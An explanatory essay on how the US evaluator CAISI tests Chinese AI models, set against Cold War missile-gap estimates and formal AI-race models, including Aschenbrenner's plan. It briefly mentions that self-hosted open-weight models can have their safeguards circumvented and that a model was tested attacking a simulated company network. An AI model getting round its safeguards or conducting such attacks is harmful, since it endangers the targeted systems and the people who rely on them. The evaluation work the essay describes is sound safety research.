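# Measuring rivals' AI: threat assessment and tests of Chinese models in American race plans

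## Government AI evaluators and the three race plans

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of Chinese and American artificial intelligence models. CAISI is a small unit that tests such models within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 sets of tasks. The DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report "a groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI".

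CAISI has since published four more assessments of Chinese models. Three prominent American plans for winning an AI race rest on estimates of who is ahead and by how much: Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, and the US government's AI Action Plan (2025). The plans differ on what the race is for, so each requires different facts about Chinese AI.

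### Models, benchmarks and evaluators

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text and then refine until they can answer questions, write software or, with access to tools such as a web browser, work through multi-step tasks as "agents". A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time, and newer models soon replace it. In September 2025 CAISI used OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 as its leading American models; by May 2026 it was using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, CAISI also describes a Chinese "domestic frontier" and a worldwide frontier among open-weight models. A model can reach either of these while trailing the best American systems.

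A model's weights are the numbers, usually many billions, that developers set through training and that determine how the model responds. OpenAI keeps the weights of GPT-5 to itself and sells access over the internet. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 without its weights, which it planned to release on 27 July. Until then, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), outside developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves.

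Every Chinese model in CAISI's published assessments was open-weight or about to become so. Open weights make testing easier because CAISI can run a model without the developer's help, as it did with DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cloud processors of its own choosing. But according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its *safeguards*, the measures that stop it from helping with harmful requests, however well those safeguards resist prompts designed to get around them. American companies release open-weight models too, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the four American models in the September 2025 comparison.

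A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score models to compare them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* calls it "essentially a standardized test for AI". ExploitBench, one of the tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), uses 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model has to get as far as it can towards turning each flaw into a working attack. Other benchmarks use competition mathematics or graduate-level science questions. The score is usually the percentage of tasks that the model solves.

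NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) likens models to students and benchmark tasks to exam questions. A student who has seen the questions beforehand gets an inflated score, and so can a model, because public benchmark tasks can end up in its training data. CAISI therefore also uses tests that it keeps private. In one of these, PortBench, the model receives a working command-line tool (a program that the user operates by typing) and has to rewrite it in another programming language.

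Developers choose which benchmark scores to publish for their own models. A *government evaluator* is a public body that runs tests itself. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) compares this work to that of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets safety standards for manufacturers. CAISI has no comparable power to set standards. American companies let it test their models under voluntary agreements, and nobody in the federal government or at the leading firms is legally required to listen to it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted in July 2026. Britain has a similar body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which assessed Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI.

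### CAISI's names, place in government and budget

The Biden administration founded the unit as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, under the president's executive order on AI. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, its purpose was to assess the risks of AI, publish safety benchmarks and convene a consortium of interested parties on responsible development. It also tested models with its British counterpart before developers deployed them.

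On 3 June 2025 Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for regulation and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The renamed centre kept the job of testing for dangerous capabilities. It was also explicitly assigned to assess how foreign systems compare with American ones, how widely people adopt them, and whether they contain backdoors, meaning hidden features that would let an outsider misuse them. NIST later presented the DeepSeek comparison as a response to the AI Action Plan, although the centre had been given this assignment some weeks before the plan was released.

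In autumn 2026 CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change presumably followed from President Trump's order that federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The center's duties hardly changed. All the published assessments of Chinese models carry the older name, CAISI, which remains the practical one to use.

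CAISI is still formally part of NIST, whose head is also its acting director because it has no permanent one, but its place is less settled in practice. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a 12 October report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

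CAISI has a small budget for this work. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, counting a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, as well as the $10 million that Congress appropriates. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times that budget and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. In the summer of 2026, a House committee was working on a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million. Another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, proposed $100 million.

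### The three plans

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay series, in June 2024. He argued that AI able to do an AI researcher's work could plausibly exist by 2027 and would then speed up AI research itself, leading within a few years to superintelligence, meaning machines far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. He saw the race as a question of which state gets there first, and by how much. He thought a lead of a year or two could decide a war and would also give the leader time to take precautions.

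*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. Scale AI supplies data and tests to AI developers and has built a chemistry benchmark with CAISI. The paper's central claim is that if one major power made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by physical attack. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. On this view, the danger is a rush to dominance. States compete in economic and military strength while watching one another for signs that such a bid has begun.

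The White House issued its own plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. Its premise is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem (the companies, data centres, chips and models on which others build) will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Superintelligence plays almost no part in the plan. The race it describes resembles a contest for markets, decided by whose models people around the world choose to use. The plan orders CAISI, among many other measures, to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results.

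### The published assessments

Five sets of findings on Chinese models have come out under CAISI's name. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, was formerly called Zhipu AI.

| Published | Models | Developer | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Performance, censorship, adoption |
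| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Performance, cost |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Performance, safeguards, security |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Cyber capabilities (preliminary, with UK AISI) |

CAISI has become quicker. It published its findings on Kimi K2 Thinking five weeks after Moonshot released the model, and those on Kimi K3 after one week, though the K3 evaluation was far narrower. Censorship and adoption were prominent in 2025 but are missing from the key findings of 2026, which are increasingly about hacking ability.

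In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*), but the two July assessments came out anyway. No assessment of a Chinese model seems to have followed them. In late November 2026 the centre's website, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still featured GLM-5.2 as news. Meanwhile, the Chinese developer Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*).

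On that website, NIST says one of CAISI's duties is to test for capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The next duty listed is to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. The first duty is *safety testing*, which means testing an AI system to find out whether it could cause unacceptable harm, through misuse or through its own behaviour. The chemistry benchmark that Scale AI built with CAISI is an example. It has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and its makers wanted to learn how much a model could help a novice.

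Counting how often people download DeepSeek's models, as CAISI did in 2025, is harder to describe as safety testing. A crash-test laboratory has no reason to report a foreign carmaker's sales. Most of CAISI's work on Chinese models, including the Kimi K3 assessment, falls somewhere between these examples. In that assessment, testers had the model attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers and recorded how far it got through a 32-step attack. A safety tester would do this to learn how a criminal could use the model, but an official trying to win the AI race could run the same test to measure Moonshot's progress. That official would compare the score with those of the best American models, as CAISI and UK AISI did. Is measuring a rival's AI just safety testing applied to foreign products, or is it a different kind of work that uses the same tests?

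## What a threat assessment is

Measuring a rival is an old job of governments, and its usual product is a *threat assessment*: a judgement of what harm another actor could and would do. Defence analysts often condense the idea into a rule, that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the rule to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it this way:

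Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Singer was writing about disarmament and wanted states to hand their weapons over to the United Nations. His formula describes what a government believes about a rival, and the belief may be badly wrong.

It also leaves out the side that feels threatened. TaoSecurity's *Threat Term Used Properly in Government Report* (2006), a post on a computer-security blog, defines a threat as a party able and intending to exploit a vulnerability in an asset. Its example is an intruder who uses a hole in Microsoft's web server software to take control of a server. If the owner closes the hole, the intruder is as skilled and hostile as before but can no longer get in that way. What has changed is a third factor, *exposure*, which is how open the things one values are to what the rival can do. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government,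 also uses three factors to describe cyber threats, but its third is "targeting", meaning how narrowly and persistently an attacker goes after a particular organisation. Of all these factors, exposure is the only one that defenders can reduce by themselves.

With exposure added, the rule becomes:

threat = capability × intent × exposure

Nobody has units for these quantities, so nobody can calculate the result. But multiplying the factors means that a large arsenal counts for nothing in the hands of a close ally, whereas adding them would still give it some weight. Britain's nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, yet no American government treats them as a threat. Greenhough makes the same point about the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet collapse removed the intent but left the weapons.

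Exposure can also be close to zero. In September 1961 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles. Most were within reach of NATO targets in Europe, but none could hit the United States from where they stood. The estimate was later published as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). In it, the agencies also judged that the few Soviet missiles able to hit the United States were a grave threat to a number of American cities but only a limited one to American nuclear forces. The two judgements differed only because the cities were more exposed than the forces, since the missiles and the intentions behind them were the same.

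A factor near zero is less reassuring than a factor of zero. If a rival's intent to attack rises from one-tenth to one-half on some scale, the threat grows fivefold even if the rival adds no weapons. Intentions can change faster than arsenals, and they are harder to see. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo has argued that observers disagree about a rival's intentions partly because they look at different indicators. Planners are therefore reluctant to rest a country's safety on a low estimate of intent.

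### Scores, net assessments and verification

A benchmark score is one input to the capability term, and it resembles a count of tanks. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing Threats to U.S. Vital Interests* complains that *The Military Balance*, a standard reference on the world's armed forces, mainly counts hardware, often without context such as maintenance, training and doctrine. Heritage is promoting its own index, but the complaint is fair. A benchmark score doesn't show what anyone could do with the model outside the test, just as a count of tanks doesn't show how many would work when needed.

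*Net assessment* compares the strengths and weaknesses of two sides to work out how a contest between them would go. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960) comes close to one. American analysts calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 intercontinental missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to be very sure of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They then considered what the United States would have left: bombers already in the air, some protected missile sites, aircraft carriers, and submarines at sea. They concluded that Soviet planners would not regard even 500 missiles as "decisive military superiority". A rival can be the weaker side in such a comparison and still be a serious threat, because it may be able to do terrible damage before it loses.

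*Verification* means checking whether a party is keeping to an agreement. The agreement sets a standard, such as a maximum number of missiles, and often grants a right to inspect. No treaty limited Soviet missiles in the 1950s, so American analysts had neither. They had to estimate the number and purpose of the missiles from outside a closed country.

### The missile gap

The "missile gap" came from intelligence estimates of the late 1950s, which implied that between 1960 and 1964 the Soviet Union might have more working intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States (Licklider 1970, *The Missile Gap Controversy*).

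In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful ICBM test, and the first two Sputnik satellites followed in October and November. In December the American agencies issued a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). They expected the Soviet Union to have up to 10 prototype ICBMs ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought it could have 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or at most three years of the first ones. The analysts had little evidence. They knew of four launches from the new Soviet test range at Tyuratam, two of which had put the Sputniks into orbit. They chose 500 as an "arbitrary" definition of a substantial force, then estimated when the Soviet Union could reach it.

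In November 1958 a panel of missile specialists from industry and the armed forces expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests by July 1959. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been only 15, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a declassified CIA history. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", and the agencies dropped the idea that it was a crash programme. They still disagreed about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have on launchers in mid-1961. The table shows their estimates; the August 1960 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memorandum from May 1961.

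| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 |

The true number was four, as analysts worked out later in the 1960s. Parkinson and Potter give four launchers in mid-1960, four in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 and 91 in mid-1963. The majority estimate in February 1960 had been too high by a factor of 35 to 50. In the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence committee staffer, counts only two Soviet ICBMs deployed by the end of 1960. He adds that the United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

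Soviet factories probably could have built hundreds of missiles, as the agencies had judged. But the first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, was huge and awkward. Crews could not leave its supercold fuel in the missile for long, and each site needed a huge amount of equipment. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few and hurry on with a smaller successor. At the time, the analysts did not know this, so when they saw SS-6 tests continuing, they inferred that the missile would be widely deployed.

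Photographs did most to correct them. American U-2 aircraft had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights stopped after Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960, on a mission that would have photographed two suspected missile sites. That August a Corona satellite returned the first usable pictures from space, and better pictures in June and July 1961 revealed two ICBM complexes under construction. In May 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who was spying for Britain and the United States, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. Parkinson and Potter think his word alone would not have settled the matter, but it fitted what the other sources were beginning to show. In September the agencies cut their figure to 10–25. Their forecasts also improved. They now expected 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

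### How assumption replaced observation

By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have been deploying ICBMs. It could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. Air Force intelligence took this to mean that the United States was missing the evidence. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, was less sure. He estimated that a force of the projected size would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and it was hard to see how they could have left no trace.

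In the August 1960 estimate, published as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies wrote that they had too little direct evidence to establish the scale of the Soviet programme, so they reasoned partly from Soviet strategic ideas, Soviet production habits and their own sense of the programme's tempo. The Army's intelligence chief correctly objected in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient would lead to "unrealistic over-estimation". The political scientist Robert Jervis later made the general point that the more ambiguous the data are, the more observers rely on their existing theories to interpret them.

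The Air Force believed that the Soviet Union wanted military superiority and would build whatever that took. Its intelligence chief was still dissenting in September 1961, and one of his four reasons, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), was that the Soviet Union's "aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". Singer's formula, which multiplies capability by intent, fails here because an analyst who infers capability from hostility counts the hostility twice.

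Assumptions can also make figures too low. The 1961 photographs showed that Soviet planners wanted more medium-range missiles than the agencies had assumed.

### How estimates became arguments for spending

A claimed gap is a comparison of two numbers. Thielmann describes the public comparison as one of "apples and oranges" because it set the missiles that the Soviet Union could build against those that the United States planned to build. This comparison supported calls for a larger American programme. Air Force generals used it against President Eisenhower's defence policy, with support from Democratic senators, including John F. Kennedy. In October 1960, as the Democratic candidate for president, Kennedy said on television that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. In *Of myths and missiles*, Day rejects the common story that officials kept Kennedy in the dark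 until he took office.

The Air Force and the Democrats both gained from high figures, though Thielmann cautions that their motives are hard to establish. The low figures also served an interest. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and say that these supported the short-term interests of the individual services. Those services must include the Army and the Navy, whose estimates were closest to the truth and which presumably did not want the Air Force's budget to grow. Knowing who gains from an estimate is a reason to check it, but does not show whether it is accurate.

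Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, also gained. He boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. This worked for a time, and in June 1959 CIA analysts accepted as fact his claim that mass production of ICBMs had begun.

Officials who tried to lower the figures met with suspicion. In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the new estimates covered what the Soviet Union would probably do, while earlier ones had covered what it theoretically could do. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by demanding to know why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed", and the committee's counsel cross-examined Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, until late in the afternoon. By then a lower number sounded like an excuse for a smaller budget.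 It is much harder to say how many missiles the United States bought because of the inflated figures.

### When planning for the worse case is reasonable

The people who planned for hundreds of missiles have a respectable defence. Let *p* be the probability that the rival has the larger force, *L* the loss from being unprepared if it does, and *C* the cost of preparing. If preparing would prevent the loss, it is worth the money whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. When the loss is a hundred times the cost, any probability above 1 per cent is enough. Offensive realists, a group of international relations theorists, go further. According to Tang's *Fear in International Politics*, they hold that states should always assume the worst about one another's intentions, because they can never be certain of them.

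In December 1957 the worse case was easy to defend. The Soviet Union had just beaten the United States into space, its crews had fired 22 shorter-range missiles from another test range in a single month, and most of the country had not been photographed. By the summer of 1960 the worse case was harder to defend, because analysts had spent months searching for launch sites and had found none outside the test range.

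The argument also supports taking a precaution, not changing the estimate. In 1960 the Army's intelligence chief kept the two separate. He believed that at the start of that year the Soviet Union could have fired only a few ICBMs, in an emergency and probably from test facilities. He added that for planning purposes it was still "prudent" to assume that the first operational missiles were in place. His readers could see both what he thought and how much caution he was adding. When analysts build the caution into the estimate itself, a president cannot tell how much is there and may add more. Preparing also costs money and can provoke countermeasures. The analysts of February 1960 expected a Soviet crash programme to provoke American countermeasures, and an American programme could just as well have provoked Soviet ones.

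A test of an AI model gives evidence about only part of a rival country's capability, because the developer may have better models that it has not released. The test cannot show what the country's government intends, however the model behaves. It can provide some evidence of exposure if its targets resemble real ones. Kimi K3's attack on a simulated company network is evidence of American exposure only to the extent that American companies run similar networks, and judging that requires examining the companies.

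## Situational Awareness: how large the American lead is

Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan depends on an estimate of how long China would need to match the best American systems, including unreleased systems on both sides. No benchmark measures this directly. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, two months before he published *Situational Awareness*. He says he was fired for asking outsiders to comment on a safety document. Alongside the essays, he launched a fund to invest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. AGI here means AI that can do knowledge work at least as well as people. The fund presumably gains if investors share his forecasts, much as the Air Force gained from high missile estimates.

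Kannegieter (2024) objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The date affects the plan's urgency, but the reasoning about the lead would be much the same if AGI arrived in 2040.

### From military advantage to a margin for safety

Aschenbrenner's case has four steps:

1. The first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage.
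2. China can catch up with the United States, above all by theft.
3. A country with a large lead can spend part of it on safety, and a country with a small lead cannot.
4. The size of the American lead therefore determines how much caution the United States can afford.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner supports the claim about military advantage with the Gulf War of 1991. He credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent systems to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years would be at least as large as the coalition's. He thinks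 a few months might be enough.

Aschenbrenner extends the claim to nuclear weapons, arguing that better sensors could find submarines and that swarms of tiny drones could disable an enemy's missiles. The Gulf War is weak evidence for this. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition already had its advanced equipment, whereas someone would still have to manufacture whatever a superintelligent system designed. He expects robots to take over the factories, which adds another forecast to the argument.

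In June 2024 "Situational Awareness" rated Chinese models as equal at best to those of second-tier American laboratories, but argued that China could outbuild the United States. Chinese factories could already make chips of the generation used for Nvidia's A100 processor, at perhaps two to three times the cost for the same performance. The paper forecast that electricity would be a tighter limit than chips, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the entire United States had.

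Theft worried Aschenbrenner more. In *Lock Down the Labs* he names two things worth stealing: a model's weights, which are just a large file, and "algorithmic secrets", the methods that get more ability out of the same computing power. He thought those secrets were worth as much as having ten times the computing power or more, and expected the key ones to leak to China within 12 to 24 months. As a historical example, he cites the physicist Enrico Fermi's 1940 finding that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor, which Fermi reluctantly kept secret. German physicists made a faulty measurement, rejected graphite and chose heavy water, a mistake that Aschenbrenner believes doomed their bomb project.

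Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research. He thought that with a copy, China could start its own "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, and the American lead would vanish even if China had been far behind. Tests of China's released models would not reveal this until a Chinese developer released a model built with the stolen work.

Aschenbrenner's argument about safety starts from the risk that people will not be able to control systems much smarter than themselves. He thinks the United States might have to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move a large share of its computing power from improving AI to making it safe. It could do so and stay ahead with a two-year lead, but a two-month lead would, in his view, leave no margin because fear of China would keep the country from slowing down.

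Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead would also allow a bargain with China. The United States would offer non-interference in China's affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence once it was clear that the United States would win. In return, China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence and rules for its safety. He expects China to agree because its leaders will know that they cannot win.

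### What Aschenbrenner asks of the state

He wants the government to help secure the laboratories. It would vet researchers, have them work in rooms designed for secret material, guard the data centres and have the National Security Agency or a similar body test the defences. He cites a security expert's estimate that even a crash effort by private companies would probably not stop China from stealing the weights if China made this its top priority.

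In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national project by 2027 or 2028, with trillions of dollars from Congress. The project would have a clear chain of command, bring in allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, and stop other countries from building superintelligence. He presents this mainly as a prediction, though he also calls it the only sane option. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of the forecasts, Dubach finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

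Aschenbrenner does not ask for a government evaluator in any of these three chapters. He writes that the intelligence explosion will be less like "spending a few years doing careful evaluations" than like fighting a war. But he also imagines the project's leaders having to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Their safety measurements look ambiguous, but "the latest intelligence reports" indicate that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead.

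The claim that a lead can provide time for safety work depends on an evaluator measuring that lead, because three months of safety work would use an eighth of a two-year lead but more than all of a two-month one. To decide how much time to spend, leaders would need to know how good China's best system is, including any unreleased system, and how fast the gap is closing. American laboratories also hold models back, so the evaluator would need access to those models too to work out the size of the lead.

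### Spending the lead in a model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race that can be used to calculate the leader's margin for safety. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

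A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. A team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader takes precautions *s*, the follower can win only by taking fewer than *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff from overtaking is therefore just under *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower receives (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

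*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1. This is the result that Armstrong and his co-authors give.

| Lead Δ | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety *s* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
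| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster to a third of its previous level when enmity is 0.5, but only from 80 to 60 per cent when enmity is 1.

In this model, the leader almost literally "spends the lead" on safety, since its safety level exceeds its rival's by exactly the size of its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, who later extended the model, give the follower's safety level in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) as (1 − *e*) × Δ/*e*, where Δ is the lead and *e* is enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the follower's safety level is 0.2 and the leader's is 0.4.

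The model has no unit of time, but its leads can be matched to Aschenbrenner's months. A lead (Δ) of 1 is just enough for the leader to take complete precautions without falling behind a rival that takes none. If complete precautions took six months, a two-month lead would be a Δ of one-third. Against a rival with enmity of 1, the leader would then run a two-in-three chance of disaster, while a six-month lead would reduce the chance to zero. A two-year lead would make the leader no safer than a six-month one. So Aschenbrenner is right, in this model, that a longer lead makes the leader safer, but only up to the time that complete precautions take, and nobody has a good estimate of that time.

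The equations also show what a wrong estimate would cost. Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone knows the true gap. Suppose instead that enmity is 0.5 and that only the leader is mistaken:

- If the lead is 0.4 and the leader thinks it is 0.2, it takes precautions of 0.4 when it could have afforded 0.8. It still wins, but the chance of disaster is 60 per cent where it could have been 20.
- If the lead is 0.2 and the leader thinks it is 0.4, it takes precautions of 0.8. The follower wins with precautions of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent where it would have been 60.

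Overestimating and underestimating the lead both make a disaster more likely, which is a good argument for having an evaluator. Albert Einstein's regret about the atomic bomb supports the same conclusion. He had urged President Roosevelt to take up atomic research, but Emery-Xu and colleagues quote him as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

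With more than two teams, Δ is the gap between the best team and the next best, whichever country it is in. If OpenAI led a second American company by a month and China by a year, it could slow down by only a month before the second company caught up. Aschenbrenner recognises the problem when he writes that Western laboratories would have to coordinate to slow down, and a merger would solve it. The American lead over China measures how much time is available for caution only if the American laboratories are not also racing one another.

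Two of the model's assumptions make a lead look safer. One is that only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions count, as they would if a Chinese laboratory kept running dangerous experiments while an American one paused. Risk then rises, partly because the loser tends to be less careful and partly because each side benefits less from its own care.

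The other assumption is that the race happens in a single step. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues analyse a race that unfolds over time. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that when hostility is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous. That is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because he describes a very hostile race in which he believes the survival of free countries is at stake.

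### When knowledge of the gap makes a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can make a disaster more likely. They compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability, even their own; each team knows only its own; and every capability is public. Their model draws capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than recklessness in deciding who wins. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

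| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability µ | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Total ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains little from skimping on safety. But advanced AI developers know roughly how capable they are, so a body like CAISI can only move the world from the fourth column towards the fifth. In these examples, that raises the risk except in the row where enmity and µ are both low. The paper notes this exception, despite the general warning in its abstract.

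When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks. The winner is then reckless only if both teams are weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, however strong both are. Two strong teams that would have been careful without knowing each other's capability become reckless if they learn that they are evenly matched.

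All this assumes that the team with the higher score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. In their model, a team whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a score advantage of 0.2, a team wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when *m* is 6 and 98 per cent when *m* is 20. At very high *m* their model becomes the one from 2013.

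In their main example, with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous above that. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a team little even against a close rival, so teams that know they are level are not much tempted to do it. Publicity still discourages followers who learn that they are hopelessly behind. The figure of 6 applies only to this example, and the difference in risk between public and private knowledge may be small. For the same enmity and µ, the 2013 formulas put the risk at about 49 per cent either way.

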